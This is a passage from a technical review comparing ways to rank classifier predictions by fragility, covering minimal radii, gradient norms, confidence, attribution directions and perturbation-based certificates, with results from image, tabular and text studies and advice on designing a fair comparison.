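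A second input has a straight boundary at a distance of 0.5, with the other class everywhere beyond it. Its radius is five times the first input's, but a random move of length 1 crosses the boundary a third of the time. The first input counts as more fragile by radius, although random moves of this length change the second input's predicted class about a hundred times as often.

At a distance of 0.4, the order reverses, because no change of that size can flip the prediction on the second input, while about 0.8% of random directions still flip the prediction on the first. Statements about fragility to noise therefore also need to specify the size of the noise.

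### The gap between attacks and random noise

With many features, random noise can miss a nearby boundary even when there is no sliver. The CIFAR-10 image in the earlier example has 3,072 features and a minimal l2 radius of 0.28. If the boundary were flat, a random change ten times that length would cross it about once in 70 million tries.

Rossolini measured this gap on real networks. For each correctly classified image, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random l-infinity changes of a fixed size and counted a failure if any of them caused an error. The failure rate was still well below that of adversarial attacks, and became comparable only when the changes were large.

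A second experiment tested whether attacks point towards regions where noise also causes errors. Each noise sample was a random vector plus a push of length κ in the attack's direction, rescaled to the size of the attack's change. At κ = 0, this is ordinary random noise, and as κ grows, it approaches the attack. Rossolini's reference value of κ is the fourth root of the number of features, about 20 for ImageNet images. Even at that value, a typical l2 sample is still about 87° from the attack's direction.

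The table gives results for l2 changes of size 2. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies to find broad regions of error.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success rate | ResNet-50: errors under tilted noise | ViT-B: success rate | ViT-B: errors under tilted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step gradient attack | 100% | 6.9% | 91.4% | 3.9% |
| FGSM (one step) | 88.3% | 20.0% | 46.1% | 11.2% |
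| DN | 97.3% | 26.6% | 59.5% | 14.0% |

The attack that flipped the most predictions found the narrowest regions of error. FGSM failed more often, but errors were more common around the directions it found. A very small radius from a strong attack may therefore reflect a narrow region that random noise would rarely hit.

These results don't rule out using the radius to rank inputs by how often noise causes errors. If boundaries are roughly flat and each input has one main rival class, a smaller radius still means more errors under noise, even if such errors are rare. Rossolini's experiments don't test this, because they used changes of fixed sizes and did not compare noise errors with minimal radii.

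Confidence may help identify predictions that noise is likely to flip. When κ was only 5, most images with high error rates had low confidence, and confident predictions rarely flipped, even if an attack could flip them. Han and colleagues found that the predicted probability is a poor estimate of average-case robustness. One reason is that it does not depend on the noise level σ. But an inaccurate estimate can still rank predictions usefully.

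### Natural corruptions and plain errors

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether predictions that change under mild alterations are more likely to be wrong. They rotated each image slightly, changed its brightness and contrast, added noise, blurred it and compressed it. Their consistency score combines the share of these changes that keep the label with the average change in confidence.

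On unaltered data, the score detected errors less well than the probability of the predicted class in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen features, the score's AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Their explanation starts from an inequality. If an alteration flips the label, then

margin ≤ √2 × l2 norm of the change in the scores.

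Whether a prediction flips depends on its margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the scores move. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of this movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

*FragileFlow* (2026) similarly proves that a correct label stays the same if the margin is more than twice the largest change in any class score. With a margin of 3, for example, an alteration that moves every score by less than 1.5 cannot change the label. Both rules apply to any alteration, including rewording, because they measure changes in the scores, not in the input. But we usually have to run the model on the altered input to learn how far the scores move.

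Kalita and Singh avoid this problem by using a calibration set, which needs no labels. For each calibration image, they record √2 times the largest score change that any of the six alterations causes. With 999 images and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these numbers. A new image gets a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold. The probability that an image gets a certificate and its prediction still flips is then at most 5%, if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. This bound held in all 84 runs. Unlike a lower bound on the radius, the certificate covers only the chosen alterations and allows some failures.

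The consistency score did add information where confidence was misleading. It detected errors better than the margin on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, but this gain did not transfer to kinds of corruption absent from the data used to fit the detector. It also distinguished clean images from ones an attacker had already altered by up to 2/255, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. The AUROC for confidence was below 0.5 because the altered images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. Detecting altered images is a different task from finding clean images that an attack could flip.

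Stable predictions can also be wrong. On OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, many errors persisted through all the alterations, partly because the training and test data contained the classes in different proportions. A classifier biased by this mismatch can place an input far on the wrong side of the boundary, which gives a wrong prediction a large radius.

### Reliance on high frequencies

In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) argue that distance to the boundary is not enough to measure vulnerability. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool and with a multi-step gradient attack, and compared the distance at which each image's prediction flipped with the number of steps the attack took. Images at similar distances often needed very different numbers of steps.

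However, the number of steps is a weak definition of vulnerability because it depends on the attack. Halving the step size can double the number of steps without moving the boundary. A change of size 0.1 that flips a prediction does so whether the search took three steps or thirty. The distances also came from attacks, so some of the scatter may be estimation error. The experiment shows that some flips are harder for these attacks to find, but not that the true radius fails to predict which flips exist.

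Nayak and colleagues' second measure is more informative. They removed an image's highest frequency bands, which hold fine detail such as sharp edges and texture, one by one until the network changed its prediction. They call the band at which this happens the flipping frequency. A high flipping frequency means that the prediction depends on fine detail, which attacks often alter.

In an adversarially trained network, images from the most vulnerable class needed an average of 9.4 high-frequency bands to keep their label, compared with 1.1 for the least vulnerable class. But the network correctly classified only 48% of the unaltered images in the most vulnerable class and 92.5% in the least vulnerable. With only two classes that differ so much in difficulty, we can't tell how much of the vulnerability is due to high frequencies.

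Removing frequency bands moves an image along one path, so the flipping frequency resembles a directional radius for loss of detail. It should therefore help predict flips under blur or heavy compression, which a minimal radius may miss. Nayak and colleagues also report that combining the flipping frequency with distance flagged likely misclassifications more precisely than either measure alone. Those results concern errors, so they don't show that the combination predicts adversarial flips better than an accurate radius would.

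### Input margins and generalisation

Researchers have long associated large margins with good generalisation, the ability to classify new data correctly, in simpler models such as support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, examined whether the same holds for deep networks on small images. In many cases, networks with larger margins did not have clearly lower test error, whether Mouton measured the distance to the boundary in the input or in a hidden layer.

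Mouton then searched for the boundary only along the directions in which the data vary most, to approximate the set of realistic images. These constrained margins were generally better than the other margin measures at predicting which networks would generalise well. They also outperformed other recent predictors on a standard benchmark.

A two-feature example suggests why the restriction helps. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second, and an input is 2 from the boundary along the first and 0.1 along the second. The unrestricted radius is at most 0.1, but a change of 0.1 in the second feature is ten standard deviations, so new data would almost never contain it. A change of 2 in the first feature is only two standard deviations. Ordinary errors are therefore more likely to come from changes in the first feature, even though an attacker could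 cross the boundary with a smaller change in the second.

Mouton's comparisons rank whole networks, so they don't show that constrained margins identify which individual predictions are wrong. The study also found that when networks had learned training images with deliberately wrong labels, the decision boundary lay very close to those images. A small radius on a training example may therefore be a reason to check its label.

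## Radius, gradient-norm and attribution scores compared as rankings

No published study seems to have ranked the same inputs both by a gradient norm and by their radii along the gradient, LIME and SHAP directions. The closest studies each leave out part of this comparison. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the margin with the minimal radius, but not with a gradient norm. Hamdache and colleagues compared LIME's surrogate distance with distances to counterfactuals, but only as ways to spot training records. Karunanayake and colleagues tested their count of zeros in the clipped gradient only against random selection. We therefore have only indirect evidence, from tabular, text and image data, on whether a gradient norm can replace a measured radius.

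### Removing evidence until the decision flips

Records in a table often have fields that are missing, out of date or unreliable. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, test how much of a record a prediction can lose before it changes. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the columns by original field, so that all the columns encoding marital status, for example, form one group.
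2. Replace each group on its own with baseline values, normally the training averages, and record how far the margin falls.
3. Sort the groups by these falls, largest first.
4. Replace the first group, then the first two, and so on up to a limit, which is ten by default.

The flip budget is the number of groups replaced when the class first changes. If the class never changes, the flip budget is the limit plus one.

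The method also records the average share of the margin lost along this path, counting any gain as zero. Finally, it damages the record partially, for example by moving features part of the way to their baselines, and notes the lowest severity that flips the decision. The fragility score combines the three measurements:

u = ⅓ × (average margin loss + 1 ÷ flip budget + average of 1 ÷ first flipping severity)

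score = 1 − e⁻ᵘ

A kind of damage that never flips the decision adds zero to the last average. The exponential keeps the score between 0 and 1 without changing the order.

For example, the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has a margin of 8 at the input (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, replacing the first feature lowers the score to −1 and flips the decision, so the flip budget is 1. Replacing both features lowers the score to −5. The shares of the margin lost after zero, one and two replacements are 0, 1.125 and 1.625, which average 0.92. Moving both features towards the baseline together flips the decision 0.62 of the way there, or at 0.75 if we test only in steps of 0.25. The fragility score is then about 0.66.

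Cenacchi and colleagues call the full record a certificate because anyone with the same settings can recompute it. Unlike a verifier's certificate, it does not rule out flips under untested changes, as they acknowledge.

### How a count of groups differs from a radius

The flip budget counts replacements, however far each one moves the input. In the example, replacing the first feature moves the input by 3, nearly twice the minimal l2 radius of 1.6, but it counts the same as replacing a feature that is only 0.1 from its baseline. The count is not a distance, but the distance from the original record to the flipped one is an upper bound on the minimal radius.

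The count can also fail to detect a nearby boundary. If the baseline is (2, 0), replacing both features still leaves a score of 1, so the decision never flips, although the radius is still 1.6. A baseline made of training averages will often be classified as the majority class, so predictions of that class may look stable whatever their radius.

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) instead counts the fewest features whose change can flip a random forest's decision. The changed features are not limited to a fixed baseline value. In the linear example this count is 1 for every baseline, because lowering the first feature below 1/3 is enough to flip the decision.

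Even with a fixed baseline, sorting the groups only once can miss a smaller set that flips the decision. Cenacchi and colleagues checked 2,048 cases by trying every set of groups. The flip budget matched the true minimum in 86.9% of cases and exceeded it in 9.2%. These shares should add up to 100%, since the sorted path cannot need fewer groups than the minimum. Cenacchi and colleagues do not explain the missing 3.9%. A flip budget that is too large makes the prediction look more stable than it is, as does an attack that overestimates the radius.

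The severity measurement is closer to a radius. When the damage moves the features straight towards their baselines, the directional radius is the severity at which the prediction flips, multiplied by the distance to the baseline. In the example this is 0.615 × 3.16 ≈ 1.95, if we measure the severity finely enough.

### Certificates against confidence and SHAP

Cenacchi and colleagues tested the score on seven public tables, including census, banking and credit records, with nine models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. They counted a prediction as fragile if its confidence was at least 0.90 and random damage either changed its class or removed half its margin. To damage the data, they masked random groups, dropped values within groups and added noise. The fragility score did not use the results of these tests. A second experiment damaged only fields that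 had missing or unknown values in the original data.

The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | Random damage | Naturally missing fields |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.448 | 0.481 |
| Random removal order | 0.504 | not reported |
| Negative energy | 0.511 | 0.552 |
| Largest margin drop from one group | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| Permutation importance | 0.691 | not reported |
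| Grouped SHAP | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| Average margin loss | 0.756 | 0.748 |
| Full fragility score | 0.914 | 0.827 |

Negative energy is a confidence score computed from all the class scores. Permutation importance ranks fields by how much shuffling them worsens the model's performance on validation data. Grouped SHAP adds up the absolute SHAP values within each field and measures how concentrated these totals are in a few fields.

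The full score beat grouped SHAP by 0.196 under random damage and by 0.131 when the missing fields followed patterns in the data. In the main experiment, its AUROC was 0.915 (95% interval 0.905 to 0.925), and it beat negative energy for every combination of dataset, model and random seed. The interval assumes these combinations are independent, but they come from only seven datasets, so it probably understates the uncertainty about a new dataset.

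The AUROC comparison puts confidence at a disadvantage. Only confident predictions can count as fragile, but the paper's pseudocode computes the AUROC over all test records. Ranking records from least to most confident therefore puts many near the top that cannot count as fragile by definition. For another measure, Cenacchi and colleagues considered only confident predictions. The 20% of these with the lowest confidence contained 31.8% of the fragile ones, whereas a random 20% would contain about 20%.

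For the energy baseline, the paper's formula for negative energy with two classes and a margin m becomes log(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)), which rises with m. Energy and margin must therefore give the same AUROC, or AUROCs that sum to 1 if one ranking is reversed. For the Adult census data, the paper reports 0.361 for the margin and 0.523 for energy, so at least one figure must come from a different calculation.

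Random removal order has an AUROC close to chance, which is also puzzling because the labels come partly from masking random groups. The paper gives two AUROCs for the average margin loss (0.590 and 0.756) and two figures for the share of fragile cases in the top 20% by full score (88.9% and 91.4%). The advantage over grouped SHAP is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

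A smaller experiment compared the parts of the score on three datasets. The flip budget alone had an AUROC of 0.812, the severity measurement 0.720 and the average margin loss 0.640, while the full score reached 0.976. The flip budget, which is a count, did better than the measurement most like a radius, but the labels partly reflect the removal of whole groups.

The study did not test a gradient norm or a minimal radius. A loss-gradient norm computed over all records would probably do badly on these labels. With two classes, its confidence factor is at most 0.1 when confidence is at least 0.90, but can reach 0.5 when the prediction is uncertain. The normalised margin avoids this factor, but neither score works on the tree models.

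### Word-importance rankings in text

For text, the closest evidence comes from work on detecting inputs that an attacker has changed. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) ranks the words of a text by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time and measures how far the network's representation of the text moves each time. A small network then uses the importance scores and these movements to decide whether someone has tampered with the text.

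The comparison covers four ways to rank the words. The gradient ranking sums the l2 norms of the loss gradient over the pieces of each word, with the loss computed using the predicted label. Attention rollout tracks attention to each word through the network's layers, and Grad-SAM combines attention with gradients. The fourth method picks words at random.

The experiments covered three datasets of reviews and news, three attacks and two language models, with 1,000 test texts for each combination. Masking words moved the representation about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. This ratio was nearly the same whether the masked words were chosen by the gradient ranking (1.93) or at random (1.88).

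The ranking mattered more for detection. On news articles classified by RoBERTa, one of the two language models, the detection scores were as follows.

| Attack | Random words | Attention rollout | Grad-SAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word substitution) | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.788 | 0.845 |
| TextFooler (word substitution) | 0.775 | 0.796 | 0.843 | 0.887 |
| DeepWordBug (changes to characters) | 0.781 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.895 |

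Part of the gap between gradients and random words may arise because all randomly chosen words get an importance of 1, so the detector also loses the information in the importance scores. Attention rollout beat gradients in one case, by 0.902 to 0.897, for DeepWordBug attacks on the other language model. For attacks that substitute words, Tuck and Verma found a correlation of 0.65 between how well a ranking picked out the changed words and how well the detector worked.

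These results support using gradient norms to rank words within a text, which is easier than ranking texts. With two classes, the loss gradients for all words in a text share the same confidence factor, which does not affect their order. This factor varies between texts and can reverse the order of the texts.

*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) compares explanations before and after an attack on a text. LIME and SHAP were among the attributions that changed most, and the plain gradient changed least. The study counts a large change as good, because an explanation should change when the decision does. When the study judged attributions by deleting words, the plain gradient did moderately well and beat gradient × input, although gradient × input had done much better than the plain gradient on the first test. Neither test shows which unaltered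 texts are easy to flip.

For reworded text, a fair comparison could also include the spacing of an input's nearest neighbours in the network's representation. Rewording turns a text into another plausible text, so the arrangement of plausible texts around the input may matter as much as its distance to the decision boundary.

### Image attackability measures

Researchers have tried to predict which images are easy to attack since they began studying small radii. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced an "adversarial distance", calculated from a map of how each pixel affects the class scores. A value closer to 1 means the image should be harder to push into a given target class. The paper's evidence included averages for pairs of classes, which are less informative about individual images.

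Some newer measures use a radius directly. Sridhar defines attackability as the reciprocal of the minimal radius, with a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. This reverses the order of the radii, so its AUROC is the same as the radius's. However, average attackability and average radius can give different rankings. Radii of 0.1 and 1.9 have a higher average than two radii of 0.5, which suggests less fragility, but their average attackability is also higher, at 5.3 instead of 2. Sridhar also describes the linear estimate as a conservative lower bound for nonlinear models, but the estimate can exceed the true radius, as in the earlier curved example, where the estimate is 1 and the true radius is 0.66.

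*OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) describes two measures that rely on a substitute model. IAARS trains a network to recognise images with a small minimal radius on the substitute, then applies that network to new images and models. ZGP, proposed by Karunanayake and colleagues, counts near-zero gradient components. Liang and colleagues' own measure, object texture intensity, needs no classifier. It applies an edge filter to the image, adds up the absolute values of the output inside the main object and divides by the size of the whole image. If two objects have equally strong texture but one fills 50% of its image and the other 10%, the first image scores five times as high.

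Liang and colleagues found that images with small or weakly textured objects were easier to attack. They argue that such images lie closer to the decision boundary because they contain less information about their class. A measure based on these properties is useful when no suitable model is available, but it gives an image the same score for every classifier, while the minimal radius can differ greatly between classifiers.

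The evaluation compares the attack's success rate on the images a measure ranks as most attackable with its success rate on random images. The formula counts an attack as successful whenever the final class is wrong, which includes images the classifier got wrong before the attack unless these are removed first. Small, faint objects are hard to classify, so part of the measure's success could come from finding ordinary errors.

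### When a gradient norm can match or beat a measured radius

The true radius ranks predictions perfectly if fragility means that some change of a given size flips the decision. A gradient norm can therefore rank them better than the measured radius only if the measurement contains errors or the fragility labels are based on a different definition.

A noisy or truncated search is one such case. Suppose the logarithms of the true radii have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the search adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. The measured and true values then have a correlation of 0.71, so a gradient score whose correlation with the true values is 0.8 would do better. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the search's correlation rises to 0.98, and it does better than the gradient score. Search errors can be large, as in the earlier evidence, where HopSkipJump's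 median distance after 1,000 queries was more than eleven times the median after 20,000.

Some short searches also add little to a gradient score. Scionis and colleagues adapted a strong attack so that it starts with a first-order estimate of the distance, then shrinks the permitted change after a success and expands it after a failure. If we stop this search almost immediately, its result still depends heavily on the first estimate. Nobody seems to have compared short searches with gradient norms on the same inputs.

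Poor attribution directions are another source of error, because the length of each ray depends on its direction. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) used LIME and SHAP to explain the decisions of classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic, in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. On the NSL-KDD dataset, repeated LIME runs on the same neural network gave lists of top features with an average overlap of only 0.17, where 1 means identical lists. The LIME and SHAP rankings for that network had a correlation of −0.137, so they probably did not both point along the shortest path to the boundary.

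*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) likewise reports that LIME and SHAP explanations of a neural network were much less stable than those of DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network, and the study therefore excluded LIME and SHAP from its main analysis. Stability between runs is not enough to make an explanation reliable, either. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found perfect overlap between LIME runs in six of twelve settings, but when they changed the sampling to respect the rules of network traffic, the average overlap in those six fell to 0.575. These studies show that attribution directions can be unreliable, but they did not measure ray lengths, so they do not show that a gradient norm would rank better.

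Ties also make a measured radius less useful for ranking. Suppose a search finds a flip for 60% of the fragile predictions and none of the stable ones. The other 40% tie with the stable ones, so the AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A gradient norm with an AUROC of 0.85 would beat it, and using the norm only to break the ties could do better than either. The fragility certificates give some indirect support for this. With a limit of ten removals, the flip budget has at most eleven values, and adding two finer measurements raised its AUROC from 0.812 to 0.976.

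Results from whole models show a similar effect when almost every prediction flips. Huang and colleagues measured how well drift, their warning sign from a short attack, ranked image encoders by how many predictions they would lose in a longer attack. With l-infinity changes of 0.25/255, the median encoder kept 56% of its predictions after 100 steps, and the rank correlation was 0.842. With changes of 1/255, the median encoder kept 1.3%, and the correlation fell to 0.388 because the encoders differed little in how many predictions they kept.

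A loss-gradient norm contains a confidence factor, so labels that depend on confidence can favour it. This might happen when "fragile" means wrong or likely to change under mild noise. Kalita and Singh's results indirectly support the case where it means wrong, since confidence detected errors on unaltered images better than their perturbation score did. But confidence itself should then perform better than the norm, unless the slope adds useful information. The labels in the fragility certificates could instead put the norm at a disadvantage, because they include only confident predictions.

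The labels can also come from a gradient attack that shares the norm's weaknesses. Under the first-order approximation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the loss-gradient norm should predict where a one-step attack succeeds. If saturation makes the norm tiny, the attack may also fail. Ranking the input as stable then counts as correct, even if a different attack could change the predicted class with a small perturbation.

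*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an experiment with eight small digit classifiers trained for each of several target values of the gradient norm of the true class's output. A multi-step gradient attack succeeded more often on the models with larger norms. The experiment did not test whether the norm ranks inputs by fragility within one model, or whether the result holds for attacks that don't use gradients.

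### When the radius should rank better

A well-measured radius should give a better ranking than the gradient norm when the slope changes between the input and the boundary, as in the earlier ReLU example. A ray search can detect this change, which the gradient at the input does not capture.

The radius is also a better measure than the plain gradient norm when margins and slopes vary widely between inputs. The normalised margin accounts for both, so a long search for the radius is justified only if the radius is better than the normalised margin too.

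Limits on how inputs can change are another reason to measure distances. Suppose the feature with the largest gradient component is a date of birth, which cannot change. The full gradient norm still includes it, so the prediction may look fragile even if no valid change to the input can flip the prediction. Leaving fixed features out of the gradient helps, but it does not show whether the other features can change enough to reach the decision boundary.

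The gradient norm can't rank inputs for tree ensembles, so even a rough search that uses only labels is more informative. Some decisions also require a distance rather than a ranking. If measurement error is at most 0.2, a radius of 0.3 means that the error can't change the classifier's output. We can't determine this from a gradient norm of 0.3 without the margin and some knowledge of the curvature.

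### Running costs

The next table gives approximate numbers of model calls per input, counting a backward pass as one call.

| Score | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Margin or confidence | 1 |
| Gradient norm or normalised margin | 2 |
| Radius along the gradient | about 22 |
| Word masking with 20 words | about 22 |
| Fragility certificate with 14 groups | 40 |
| Distance found by the DDN attack | 1,000 |
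| Radius along a LIME direction | about 5,020 |
| Distance found by a penalty search | 30,000 to 51,000 |

The table assumes about 20 queries for each ray search, and more if the search must first look for early flips in small steps. The certificate uses one call for the original prediction, one per group, one per removal and one per severity for each kind of damage. For 14 groups, the table assumes ten removals and five severities for each of three kinds of damage, which gives 1 + 14 + 10 + 15 = 40 calls.

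For a differentiable network, a LIME ray is an inefficient way to estimate the radius. DDN takes a fifth as many calls, and in the comparison by Brau and colleagues, its average distances were only 10% to 19% above the best known. LIME makes more sense for trees or for models that return only outputs, but even there it should be compared with a query-only attack given the same 5,000 or so calls.

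El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured the average time per explanation, in milliseconds, across four intrusion-detection datasets. They timed standard versions of each method and versions adapted to follow the rules of network traffic. For example, fields specific to TCP, a common internet protocol, must be zero for other kinds of traffic.

| Classifier | Attribution | Standard | Rule-respecting |
|---|---|---|---|
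| Neural network | DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 54.6 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 65.1 | 828.8 |
| Neural network | LIME | 92.2 | 1,690.6 |
| Random forest | SHAP | 13.9 | 248.5 |
| Random forest | LIME | 127.3 | 1,738.0 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.10 | 1,990.7 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 123.4 | 1,737.4 |

At these rates, explaining a million of the neural network's decisions one after another would take about 12 minutes with integrated gradients, 26 hours with standard LIME and 20 days with rule-respecting LIME. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report their hardware or how they measured the times, so the figures may not transfer to other systems.

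The timings do not include a gradient norm. Integrated gradients took 0.70 milliseconds, and it averages gradients at several points, so a single gradient on the same network should take less time. SHAP's speed depends strongly on the model. On XGBoost, its standard version was more than a thousand times faster than LIME, so LIME is not always the faster way to get a search direction for tree models.

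### Designing a fair test

A direct comparison would compute the radius, gradient-norm and attribution scores on the same inputs and take the fragility labels from an independent test, as described earlier. That test could use missing fields or rewording as well as adversarial changes. The changes should be sized so that many predictions flip and many don't, because the comparison would be uninformative if nearly all or nearly none flipped.

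A comparison of rankings should include confidence, the margin and the normalised margin alongside the radii and gradient norms. Every gradient should use the predicted label and be measured in the norm dual to the one used for the input change. Reporting the norms of both the margin gradient and the loss gradient would show how much of the result is due to confidence. Researchers should choose settings such as LIME's neighbourhood width on separate data, and should keep inputs with no label flip in the ranking as ties.

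Each method should also get the same amount of computation in each round, which might be 2, 25, 1,000 or 5,000 model calls per input. A gradient norm cannot use 5,000 calls, but a search for the radius can, so the results would show how much computation the radius needs before it beats the norm. The comparison should report milliseconds on the same hardware as well as call counts, because batching and special algorithms for trees can make a large difference to speed.

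The best way to compare two scores is to resample the inputs many times and calculate the difference between their AUROCs on each resample. If a test has 500 fragile and 500 stable predictions and both AUROCs are close to 0.80, each has a standard error of about 0.014. When the two scores are computed on different inputs, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±0.039. When they are computed on the same inputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the interval shrinks to about ±0.017, which is narrow enough to detect a difference of 0.02. With several datasets or models, the resampling should also draw whole datasets or models, because inputs from the same dataset or model are not independent evidence about how the scores would compare on a new one.

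Results for correct predictions and errors should be reported separately. Suppose half of the "fragile" group consists of inputs that the classifier got wrong before any change, and a score ranks all of these as the most fragile. If the score separates the other fragile inputs from the non-fragile ones no better than chance, its AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 overall, but only 0.5 among correct predictions.
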